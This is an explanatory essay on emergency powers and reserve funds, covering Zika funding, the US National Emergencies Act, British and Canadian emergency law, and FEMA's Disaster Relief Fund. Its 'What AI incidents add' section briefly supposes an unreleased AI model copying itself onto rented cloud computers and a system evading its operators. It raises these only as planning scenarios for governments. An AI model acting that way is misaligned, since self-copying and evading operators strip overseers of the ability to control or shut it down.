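# Standing Emergency Powers and Reserve Funds for Rare Incidents, Including AI Incidents

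## What standing powers and reserve funds are, and why rare emergencies need them

Governments prepare for rare emergencies partly by deciding in advance who may act and what money they may spend. When the Zika virus reached the United States, the health department had legal powers for epidemics but almost no money set aside for one. Zika spreads mainly through mosquito bites, and it can cause severe brain defects in babies whose mothers catch it while pregnant. On 22 February 2016, President Obama's administration asked Congress for nearly $1.9 billion to fight it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding*, the House and the Senate passed rival bills in May, disagreed over which clinics could receive the money and which other programmes should lose theirs, and began a seven-week recess in July without an agreement. Obama signed a $1.1 billion package on 29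 September, 220 days after the request. By then, a journalist's running tally reproduced by Fortune (2016) had reached 23,135 cases in US states and territories.

In the meantime, officials redirected $589 million from other uses in April, $510 million of it left over from the fight against Ebola. Health officials interviewed for *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, recalled having to check that money voted for Ebola could lawfully pay for Zika vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted to warn pregnant women in Puerto Rico but could find no federal money for the materials, and private donors eventually paid for them. Officials took another $44 million from grants that help states prepare for emergencies. Los Angeles County said that, as a result, it could not fill 17 vacancies at its public health laboratory, according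 to *Zika funding battle steals states' public health emergency money* (Sun, 2016).

The response had other constraints besides cash. Some members of Congress objected that the administration had yet to commit much of the April money, and we cannot tell from the case count how many infections a quicker vote would have prevented. Still, a fund for this purpose already existed, the Public Health Emergency Fund. According to WGBH's *A permanent fund that could help fight Zika exists, but it's empty* (2016), Congress created it in 1983 with $30 million and added money only twice, in 1987 and 1993, and it held $57,000 when Zika arrived.

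### The five parts

A *standing authority* is a legal or organisational power granted in advance for use in an emergency. A *reserve fund* is money set aside in advance that officials can spend in an emergency without a new budget decision. The 1983 fund was called a reserve fund but did not meet this definition.

Any such arrangement has to specify what triggers it, who decides, what they may do, what pays for it and when it ends. In 2018 Congress created a second American health fund, the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, which is a convenient example.

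The *trigger* is the event, finding or measurement that allows officials to use a power or release money. For the 2018 fund, it is an infectious disease emergency or a significant potential for one to occur imminently. This lower bar allowed the health secretary to open the fund for COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, nine days before declaring a public health emergency.

That same secretary makes the decision. A *declaration* is an official's formal statement that the trigger has been met.

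The permitted actions are to "prevent, prepare for, or respond to" an infectious disease emergency. That covers airport screening and laboratory equipment, but not the response to a hurricane or a radiation leak.

GAO found that the fund held $560.5 million at the end of May 2023. Most of it came from two emergency votes in 2020, so *replenishment*, or refilling a fund after money is spent, still depended on Congress.

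This fund's balance carries over from year to year, but emergency money often has an *expiry date*, or sunset. This is the date on which a power, order or fund ends unless someone renews it. Most of the Zika package, for example, had to be committed by 30 September 2017.

The 1983 fund had a trigger, a decision-maker and a generous list of permitted actions. With $57,000 behind them they were worth very little.

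### Kinds of power and kinds of money

Some powers are always in force. An American agency, for example, can generally move money within a single budget account at any time, though it often has to notify Congress. Others take effect only after an emergency is declared. The health secretary may let a state reassign federally funded health workers only during a declared public health emergency and at a governor's request. Declaring an emergency takes time, but it also makes clear to everyone that the rules have changed, which a permanent power does not.

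*Pre-delegation* deals with a different delay, the time it takes to reach a senior decision-maker, such as a minister in the middle of the night. A superior authorizes a subordinate in advance to make a decision normally reserved for the superior. The drawback is that the superior no longer sees the facts before the subordinate acts on them.

Emergency money varies in a similar way. Money already in the account is the safest. Promised money depends on an insurer, lender or donor keeping an agreement to pay when a condition is met. According to the World Bank, Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme used this kind of arrangement. The Kenyan government budgeted for normal years, and Britain's aid department committed in advance to pay for larger transfers to herding families in extreme years.

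Other emergency money still needs a vote by the legislature, though legal wording can obscure this. The statute behind the 1983 fund, as the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints it, authorises appropriations of "such sums as may be necessary", which allows Congress to put money in the fund but does not itself provide any. Officials told GAO that preparing an emergency request and getting it approved inside the government can take two to three months. Congress can start debating the request only after that.

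Most of the world's disaster money still arrives late. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that donors and lenders had arranged only 1.1 percent of international crisis finance in advance in 2022, up from 0.5 percent in 2017. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The State of Pre-Arranged Financing for Disasters* (2025) puts pre-arranged finance for 2024 at a record $9.4 billion, with less than 7 percent going to low-income countries.

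### Why rarity makes this hard

A fire brigade goes out every week, so its crews learn which equipment fails and the town can see what it is paying for. People can't learn from rare emergencies in this way until it is too late, and Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, treats the resulting neglect as a problem in its own right. One cause is that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, and for a rare catastrophe they can't think of any. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. Wiener concludes that the best argument for precaution against such catastrophes is the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself.

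The most obvious consequence is a lack of practice. By 2016 nobody had drawn on the 1983 fund for 23 years, so few officials can have had first-hand experience of using it. Working relationships may also be missing when an emergency starts. Citing a Chatham House study, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments built their response networks during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

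Unused reserves look like spare money. Spending the Ebola balance on Zika was defensible, and perhaps taking the state grants was too, but each decision left less for the next emergency. Few voters will defend a balance that has done nothing visible. Clarke and Dercon (2016) collect the evidence on this in *Dull Disasters?*, a book on disaster planning by two economists. In the United States, a presidential disaster declaration added about one point to the state-wide vote for the president's party, while spending on preparedness had no effect on elections. One study they cite tested five explanations for this and found most support for the idea that voters prefer relief paid to them personally over public goods such as warning systems.

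Mistakes also remain in instructions that nobody uses, though holding exercises can reveal some of them. Britain regularly assesses its national emergency capabilities, but 2026 was the first year it had a team challenge the assessment to find weaknesses. Clarke and Dercon observe that writing a plan becomes box-ticking if everyone expects politicians to rewrite it when an emergency happens.

Even a well-rehearsed plan may not suit the emergency that occurs. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners failed to anticipate a virus that spread through people without symptoms. The health officials GAO interviewed had faced the same problem on a smaller scale. COVID-19 required a new vaccine, while mpox required distributing an existing one. They had expected injuries after Hurricane Maria but had not foreseen how many people would need dialysis.

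### Rules or discretion

Clarke and Dercon want governments to settle a great deal before a disaster, with a plan that everyone has agreed to, a fast way of deciding on evidence, and money on standby. Without these, they argue, disaster finance works like a begging bowl. Agencies exaggerate to attract attention, donors learn to discount the appeals and delay their decisions, and nobody is sure who was responsible for paying. Under a rule set in advance, a leader has to step in to stop the money rather than to release it.

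A faster response can prevent much of the harm from an emergency. Clarke and Dercon cite an estimate that responding one month earlier could have averted more than half of Sierra Leone's Ebola cases in the West African epidemic. In 2020, a forecast of flooding in Bangladesh triggered the United Nations emergency fund's fastest allocation up to that time, according to the University of Oxford, where Dercon works.

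A fixed rule can also be wrong, and its errors take effect quickly. The evidence for fixed rules comes largely from floods, droughts and storms, which have long records and can be measured with instruments. Clarke and Dercon warn against applying their approach to wars in any simple way. The parties may also disagree about where a threshold lies or whether an event has crossed it, and Mengesha and colleagues expect such disputes with AI.

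Discretion lets an official respond to what has actually happened, but it is slow and open to abuse. Indian governments, for example, spend more on disaster relief in election years.

The five parts need not be equally rigid. A law can fix who decides, how much they may spend and when the power lapses, while leaving the choice of action fairly open. This seems the better arrangement for rare events, and the 2018 health fund comes close to it. Mengesha and colleagues make the related point that a government cannot rank unfamiliar risks accurately, but it can work out who would have to act in a given scenario and what legal powers they would need.

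### What AI incidents add

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, serious harm, or acts outside its developer's control. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) offers a narrower definition for use in law. Before releasing a powerful system, its developer would write an argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. This definition includes near misses and establishes in advance what counts as an incident, but it would presumably miss dangers that the developer had not thought to address.

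A few governments have begun to plan for such events, including China, whose national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). But all the arrangements above would struggle with AI incidents, first because they are slow. Ortega would give developers at most 24 hours to notify the government, whereas the Zika money took seven months. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what power could be used to shut it down. In their pilot, they rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI crises and judged that 12 would generally need preparation beforehand. The ratings are the team's own, and they treat them as illustrative.

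A further difficulty is that companies own most of the models and data centres involved in an AI incident, whereas a health department can buy vaccines and hire nurses. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) lists the likely responses: restricting access to a model, rolling back a service, isolating affected systems, and working with the firms that supply computing power. For each, a government needs either a company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it, and a reserve fund provides neither. For a country like Australia, the company may also be abroad.

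The cause may be the hardest part, because triggers usually name a kind of event. Australia's crisis framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these, so the nearest existing plan does not clearly apply, and officials who use it anyway will bring in the wrong people. The same damage might come from a malicious user, an ordinary fault or a system evading its operators, and investigators may need days to tell which. Under Ortega's scheme, the agency's power to examine the system and establish the cause comes after the notice and any emergency containment.

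## How emergency powers are switched on, limited and ended

The National Emergencies Act of 1976, the main American law on emergency powers, does not define an emergency, which avoids arguments over whether an event meets the definition. Declaring an emergency gives a president access to powers that Congress has written into other laws. The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018) lists 137 powers that a president can invoke alone and 13 more that need approval from Congress. These include powers to redirect military construction money, suspend legal requirements and freeze foreign assets.

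Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to restrain presidents. Goitein (2022), in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers*, testimony to a House subcommittee, traces the Act to Senator Charles Mathias's discovery that a declaration from the start of the Korean War in 1950 was still in force and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. A Senate committee then found three more forgotten emergencies, including one over a postal strike. An early draft of the Act would have let a president declare an emergency when doing so was essential to the country's defence, safety or well-being. Senators removed that wording because they thought it too broad. They expected each law that granted an emergency power to define what counted as an emergency, but most of those laws never did.

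### The American procedure

Under the Act (50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651), the president first publishes a declaration in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and sends it to Congress. Emergency powers become available only after the president names the particular laws under which officials will act, either in the declaration or in a later order.

The later orders can use one declaration for purposes that nobody had in mind at the start. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives two examples. To get round spending limits on a naval base in Bahrain, President Obama relied on the emergency that George W. Bush had declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Biden relied on Trump's COVID-19 emergency to cancel student debts, until the Supreme Court stopped him.

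While an emergency lasts, the president has to report its cost to Congress every six months. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before. Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

Emergencies have proved very easy to renew. President Carter declared one on 14 November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis, and froze Iranian government property. Every president since has renewed it. It is the oldest emergency still open in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which lists 91 declarations through June 2026. At least 47 of them were clearly still in force then, compared with the 41 that Canaparo and Larkin had counted three years earlier.

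Most of the open national emergencies support sanctions programmes under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which allows a president to block property and transactions in response to a foreign threat. IEEPA authorises sanctions only while an emergency is open, so the emergency has to last as long as the sanctions do. The high count therefore partly reflects how Congress wrote the law. But because a president can renew an emergency simply by issuing a notice, forgotten programmes can continue as easily as useful ones.

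Emergencies occasionally lapse by accident under the anniversary rule. One over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House had renewed it early one year and at the usual time the next.

### How Congress lost its veto

The Act originally allowed Congress to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, a vote of both Houses that does not go to the president. The Supreme Court removed this option in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House had overruled the immigration authorities and voted to deport a man whose student visa had expired. The Court held that any measure by which Congress changes someone's legal position must pass both Houses and then go to the president for signature or veto.

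In 1985 Congress therefore substituted a joint resolution, which a president can veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), Mathias, who sponsored the change, told the Senate that a president and a Congress who disagreed would reach the same impasse under either procedure. He was wrong, because under the original rule a bare majority in each House could end an emergency without the president's agreement. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both Houses, so a president with 34 loyal senators can keep an emergency open for years.

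The Act gives a committee 15 days to report on a resolution and the full chamber three more days to vote, but each House controls its own rules and can set these deadlines aside. In 2019 the House switched off the fast procedure for further resolutions on Trump's border emergency. In March 2025 it resolved that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for ending the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, so the 15 days could not run out. The Congressional Research Service also found that a Senate committee held the six-monthly reviews in 1980, under a chairman who had helped to write the Act, but found no sign of another review until 2005.

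By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, more than three years after Trump declared it. Biden had opposed the resolution but signed it. Congress also passed two resolutions in 2019 to end the border emergency, but Trump vetoed them.

### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada both define an emergency in law and require the legislature to approve the use of the powers. Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations, which can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can. The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Before making regulations, ministers must be satisfied that an emergency has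 happened or is about to, that regulations are urgently needed, and that existing laws may be too slow or too weak.

The regulations must be proportionate and may not ban strikes, conscript anyone or amend the Human Rights Act. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

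No government had used these powers before COVID-19 arrived, and ministers chose not to use them then. They imposed the first English lockdown on 26 March 2020 under a public health law from 1984. That law allows much more time for parliamentary approval, and the House of Commons did not vote on the lockdown until 4 May. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House, argued that the government had known about the virus too early for it to count as an emergency under the 2004 Act. His argument has some basis, because Parliament meant the Act for situations that other laws cannot handle, and ministers had another law. Under the Act, they would also have had to remake the lockdown regulations every 30 days and recall MPs from their Easter break to approve them.

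But Parliament had made frequent votes a condition of using such sweeping powers, and ministers avoided that condition. Strict limits on one power do little good if a government can use a less restricted one instead.

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 deals with this problem more directly. It defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The situation must also seriously endanger people's lives, health or safety beyond a province's capacity to cope, or seriously threaten the country's sovereignty or security. To declare a "public order emergency", the cabinet must also have reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat to the security of Canada. The Act takes its definition of such a threat from the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The part of that definition that later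 mattered covers serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose. A public order declaration expires after 30 days, both Houses of Parliament must consider it, and an inquiry must follow.

Justin Trudeau's government was the first to use Canada's Emergencies Act, on 14 February 2022. Protesters against COVID-19 rules had filled central Ottawa with lorries and blocked several border crossings. The government banned the blockades and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved, and about 280 accounts were frozen. The House of Commons approved the declaration a week later by 185 to 151, and the government revoked it on 23 February, after police had cleared the capital.

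Canadians have argued about the violence test ever since. CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet its own definition. Ministers replied that the cabinet could take a wider view than an intelligence agency, and pointed to weapons police had seized near the border crossing at Coutts, Alberta. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, found in February 2023 that the government had met the threshold, though he said he reached this conclusion reluctantly. He recommended that Parliament stop borrowing the CSIS definition.

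Richard Mosley, a Federal Court judge, disagreed in January 2024. He held that economic disruption was not serious violence, that police had dealt with Coutts under ordinary criminal law, and that the financial measures breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. He also admitted that he might have made the same decision in the ministers' place at the time. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

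The Canadian powers lasted nine days, and a commission and two courts then examined their use in detail. An American president who declares an emergency faces no comparable review. But the first court ruling came almost two years after the banks unfroze the accounts, so it was more useful as a warning to future cabinets than as a remedy for the account holders.

### How emergency powers become ordinary policy

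Until 2019, American presidents who used emergency powers for more than sanctions mostly did so in recognisable crises. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) treats Trump's emergency declaration for the border wall as the break with this practice. Congress had repeatedly refused his requests for money, and unlawful crossings were close to a 40-year low. "I didn't need to do this," Trump said of the declaration, explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster.

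Such uses have become common in Trump's second term. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) reports that in one year Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any other president since 2000 had issued in a whole presidency. The count, from the environmental law centre where Diamond works, is rough. It includes every executive order or proclamation containing the word "emergency", so it may pick up passing mentions, and it misses actions that agencies take on the president's instructions.

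The number of formal declarations has risen too. Presidents averaged about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists 11 for the first year or so of Trump's second term.

On his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency, saying that the country was producing too little energy. Agencies have since relied on the declaration to shorten environmental reviews and to stop coal plants from closing. Diamond points out that the same administration was trying to block wind power, and that its hostility contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity. This casts doubt on whether the administration really feared a shortage, since it would then presumably have wanted the wind farms too.

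The legal power behind the coal plant orders is older and does not depend on a presidential declaration. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to order a plant to run during an electricity emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand. Grid operators had usually requested these orders, often for a few days of extreme weather. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the secretary ordered it to stay available for 90 days, although neither its owner nor the grid operator had asked for the order. He renewed it in August and November. In December he issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost of keeping the plant open at $80 million by the end of September 2025.

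There is a case for caution about closing power stations while electricity demand is rising, since a demolished plant cannot supply power during a heatwave. But when a shortage is forecast over several years, regulators and legislatures have time to deal with it through normal procedures. A 90-day limit is also weak when the official who gave the order can renew it.

The tariffs were a far larger case. In February and April 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits that had persisted for decades, and used IEEPA to tax imports. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the rates included a 10 percent baseline for all trading partners and as much as 145 percent on some Chinese goods.

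On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (SCOTUSblog, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*). Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. He wrote, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so lower courts have less reason to treat it as binding.

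The ruling was about what IEEPA permits and did not end the emergencies themselves. Trump ended the tariffs the same day, but a month later he renewed the trade emergency for another year.

Tariff refunds have been slow. By 5 August, the government had repaid $100 billion of the $166 billion it owed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026). *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in November lawyers for the importers were still asking a court to make refunds automatic for every eligible business. Shoppers who had paid higher prices could not claim refunds themselves.

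After the ruling, Trump imposed a general 10 percent tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such tariffs for 150 days unless Congress extends them. The tariff expired on time in July. The administration then moved to tariffs on 60 trading partners over forced labour, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump administration just handed out $100,000,000,000 in 'Liberation Day' tariff refunds*. A fixed limit that the president could not renew ended the use of section 122, but the policy continued under another law, much as the British lockdown had gone ahead under the 1984 Act.

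Courts can do less about powers that come with no conditions, because judges have almost no legal standard to apply. Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions that require only a declaration, and judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question that is not theirs to answer. Trump's declaration of the energy emergency gave him access to one such provision, which removes the limits on the president's authority to direct investment in industry under the Defense Production Act. Diamond wants courts to examine whether the stated reason for an emergency is the real one, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it rejected the first Trump administration's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. This would help in flagrant cases, but it would also require judges to second-guess a president during real crises, when they know least.

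### Can law control emergencies?

In *The Emergency Constitution*, written in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman (2004) assumes that presidents will always find reasons to prolong emergency powers and proposes making this steadily harder. The president could act alone for a week or two. After that the powers would lapse unless a majority of the legislature voted to continue them for two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. South Africa's constitution already has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 percent for each later one.

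Cole (2004) objected in *The Priority of Morality* that Ackerman would allow too much at the start, including the detention of people against whom officials had no real evidence. Another weakness is that Ackerman's scale depends on time alone. An epidemic might be at its worst in the eighth month, when just over a fifth of the legislators could end the response. The design makes more sense for a threat like the one Ackerman had in mind, a terrorist attack followed by weeks of confusion.

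Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, doubts that law can contain emergency powers, because measures written for a crisis tend to spread into normal practice. He proposes instead that officials who see no lawful way to prevent a catastrophe may break the law, but must admit it openly and accept the public's judgement. The public might excuse the act, through a pardon or a law granting immunity, or might punish it. Because officials cannot be sure of being excused, they should think hard before acting. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he suspended the right to challenge detention in court and then asked Congress to approve what he had done.

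Dyzenhaus (2006) replies in *The Constitution of Law* that officials who may act outside the law whenever they judge it necessary are not really governed by it, and that legislatures and courts can design controls suited to emergencies. Gross's model also has a practical problem, because it suits officials who can act alone, while many emergency measures need someone else to obey. A bank, for example, has little reason to freeze an account on an order that the government admits is unlawful.

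Posner and Vermeule think both approaches rely too much on law. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has the best information and can act quickly and secretly. They acknowledge that governments make mistakes in emergencies, as they do at other times, but see no good evidence that panic makes officials systematically worse at weighing liberty against security. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents far more than statutes do.

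The history of the National Emergencies Act supports their argument about the weakness of statutes. It gives less support to their case for deference, since neither the border wall nor the tariffs required speed or secrecy, and Congress had plenty of time to consider both. Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, also challenges the assumption that acting fast means acting without rules. Staff in a hospital emergency department follow drilled protocols because they have no time to think everything through. Clarke and Dercon make a similar case for settling disaster plans in advance. Such protocols and plans work best for emergencies that resemble earlier ones.

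Most of this debate draws on a few American episodes, but Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) compared countries in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored these provisions by how much they favour the executive, based on factors such as who can declare an emergency and who must approve it. They then compared the scores with deaths in natural disasters, controlling for disaster severity. If emergency powers help governments save lives, stronger powers should be associated with fewer deaths.

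Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Presidential democracies lost fewer lives than parliamentary democracies or autocracies.

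These are correlations, and the powers may not have caused the deaths. A badly run state may have unsafe buildings and poor hospitals as well as a constitution that places few limits on its ruler. We also cannot infer much about financial crises or wars from natural disasters. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a stronger executive will protect people better.

### Making emergencies expire

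At present, an emergency continues if Congress does nothing, and American reformers mostly want to change that. Goitein's 2022 proposal to Congress would end a declaration after 30 days, or a similarly short period, unless Congress approved it, and would require Congress to approve each renewal. Canaparo and Larkin would set a two-year limit and repeal the powers for situations in which Congress has time to act. At a 2024 Senate hearing described by the Cato Institute, Democrats and Republicans appeared to agree on limiting presidential emergency powers.

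The Trade Review Act of 2025 would apply the same principle to tariffs. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it that April. A president would have to notify Congress of a new tariff within 48 hours, and the tariff would end after 60 days unless Congress approved it. The White House threatened a veto, arguing that the bill would severely limit the president's ability to respond to national emergencies and foreign threats. A year later, Diamond saw almost no prospect of such a reform while Trump was in office, because Trump would veto it.

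The White House stands to gain from that argument, but there are stronger objections. The most practical one concerns sanctions. Nearly 50 emergencies are open, so Congress would have to hold a renewal vote almost every week, and missing one could unfreeze a hostile government's money. Goitein accepts this objection and would let Congress approve sanctions programmes as a package.

A more general worry is delay. Canaparo and Larkin answer that Congress can move fast when it has to, as when it declared war on Japan one day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But members could hold up the renewal of an emergency over side issues, as they did with the Zika money, and the powers would then lapse mid-response. A guaranteed quick vote would reduce this risk. Congress has ignored such guarantees before, but in those cases the president's supporters gained from suspending the deadline for a vote. If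 an emergency ended unless Congress renewed it, they would have a strong reason to let the vote go ahead.

A vote would also be a weak check on a president whose party controls both Houses. It could even make a dubious emergency harder to challenge, because American courts give a president more latitude when Congress has approved the action.

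## How reserve funds are filled, released and emptied

Without action by Congress, a national emergency stays open, but a relief fund eventually runs out. The largest American relief fund is the Disaster Relief Fund, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses to pay for most of the federal government's immediate response to hurricanes, floods and wildfires. Congress adds money every year. It is a reserve fund in the full sense because unspent money carries over and FEMA can commit it to a new disaster without another vote.

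The Disaster Relief Fund also pays for years of rebuilding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026), "major disasters" declared by a president have accounted for more than 95 percent of the fund's commitments since 2014, and much of that money goes to long-term recovery. In 2023 FEMA still expected to commit $30 million in the following fiscal year to damage from Hurricane Katrina and the other large storms of 2005. The same account therefore has to cover both new hurricanes and old ones, which explains many of the fund's problems.

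### How FEMA works out its yearly request

The American fiscal year starts on 1 October, and FEMA usually sends Congress its budget request in February. FEMA's *Disaster Relief Fund* (2023) gives the calculations for fiscal year 2024.

FEMA calls a disaster catastrophic if it costs the federal government more than $500 million. For catastrophes that have already happened, its regional staff work with the states to estimate the coming year's costs. For smaller disasters, it uses the average cost over the previous ten years. It then adds $2 billion for the first response to new catastrophes and $1 billion for prevention, and subtracts what it expects to recover from earlier commitments.

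| Request for major disasters, fiscal year 2024 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Continuing costs of past catastrophes, including COVID-19 | 16,597 |
| Ten-year average for smaller disasters | 2,876 |
| Reserve for new catastrophes | 2,000 |
| Prevention grants | 1,000 |
| Expected recoveries | −2,362 |
| Total | 20,111 |

Only about a tenth of this was a reserve against new catastrophes. Apart from that reserve, the formula assumes no new ones, and FEMA openly tells Congress that it will need extra money if one happens. The Congressional Research Service's *The Disaster Relief Fund* (2025) traces this practice back to at least the 1980s, when such disasters were rarer. FEMA recorded three new catastrophes in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 and 12 in 2021 to 2024. In fiscal year 2024, four catastrophes that the request had not covered added more than $4.4 billion in commitments, over twice the $2 billion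 reserve.

Timing makes the estimate less accurate. FEMA bases it on December figures, and most of the wildfire and hurricane seasons fall between the budget request and the start of the fiscal year it covers. In each of the eight fiscal years through 2025, FEMA's first public forecast of the year's spending was well above its original estimate.

Leaving new catastrophes out of the yearly budget makes some sense, because nobody can forecast a particular year's hurricanes and a separate vote lets Congress see the damage before it pays. But it also makes the yearly budget look smaller than the likely bill. Since 1985 most of the fund's money has come from extra votes, so refilling it depends largely on Congress acting again.

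Budget rules can distort the request too. For fiscal year 2025 the formula put the need at almost $29 billion, but the Biden administration asked for $23.7 billion, the amount that fit within a special budget allowance for disaster relief. The Trump administration's request for fiscal year 2027, $28.38 billion, is the largest yearly request for the fund to date. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) found few details of how FEMA had arrived at that figure. Smart Cities Dive reported that a House committee approved roughly the requested amount in June.

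### What a presidential declaration releases

Normally a state's governor asks for help and the president decides whether to declare an emergency or a major disaster. An emergency declaration pays for urgent protective work and clearing debris, and a major disaster declaration can also pay for infrastructure repairs and financial help for households. In January 2026, Trump approved emergency declarations for 12 states after a winter storm linked to at least 70 deaths. According to The Independent's *FEMA could still support winter storm response in a shutdown*, FEMA had placed generators in Louisiana and Texas while states were still assessing whether they needed a major disaster declaration.

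Since 2012, the fund has kept a larger pot for major disasters and a smaller one called the base. The base pays for emergency declarations, firefighting grants and moving staff and supplies ahead of a storm. FEMA may not spend it on major disasters. When people warn that the fund is running out, they nearly always mean the larger pot.

A declaration makes people and governments eligible for help rather than releasing a fixed sum. FEMA then approves their claims and projects, and typically repays at least 75 percent of a state or local government's eligible costs. Officials can delay payment at this stage. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, insisted on personally approving every expense over $100,000. Roll Call's *Disaster relief fund threatened as partial shutdown takes hold* (2026) cites a January New York Times report that she was holding at least $17 billion in disaster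 aid for extra review.

The declaration is also discretionary. An Associated Press analysis in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) found that Trump was taking longer to approve aid and was disproportionately refusing it to Democratic-led states. A state therefore cannot count on quick help just because the fund has money. The finding does not establish a political motive, because the refused requests may have been weaker.

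### Rationing below $3 billion

When the balance of its disaster relief fund falls to about $3 billion, FEMA begins rationing, which it calls "immediate needs funding". The threshold is meant to leave enough for at least one catastrophe, according to CBS News' *FEMA's disaster relief fund hits red zone ahead of hurricane season*. FEMA began rationing at $2.8 billion in August 2017, as Hurricane Harvey hit Texas, and at $3.4 billion in August 2023.

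During rationing, FEMA keeps paying survivors directly and funding its own disaster staff, firefighting, urgent work by states and help from other federal agencies. It stops most payments for permanent repairs and prevention, and stops repaying governments for work they have already finished. These priorities make sense in the week of a hurricane, but they are hard on a small town that has borrowed to clear its roads.

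Rationing only postpones spending. It pushed about $8 billion of commitments from fiscal year 2023 into 2024, and 55 days of rationing in 2024 delayed another $9.5 billion. When a temporary budget law raised the fund's balance to $22.25 billion on 1 October 2024, the delayed projects went ahead while FEMA was also spending on Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Two months later, only $3.61 billion was left. Rationing in one year therefore helps cause a shortage in the next, and FEMA rationed in ten of the years from 2003 to 2024.

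In fiscal year 2025 FEMA avoided formal rationing even though it had forecast that the money would run out by June. Congress had by then added $29 billion in an extra vote. FEMA also recovered more from old commitments than it expected, and it moved $10.9 billion of COVID-19 payments into the following year. In its reports, FEMA attributed lower spending on 16 of the 31 other open catastrophes to "review delays". Slow approvals can preserve a balance much as rationing does, and they require no announcement.

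### The shortage of 2026

At the end of 2025 the fund held roughly $30 billion, of which $22.5 billion was temporary money under a stopgap budget law. After federal agents shot dead two US citizens in Minneapolis in January, Democrats in Congress refused to extend funding for the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, without changes to immigration enforcement. When the department's funding lapsed on 14 February, FEMA lost access to the temporary money and was left with about $9.6 billion.

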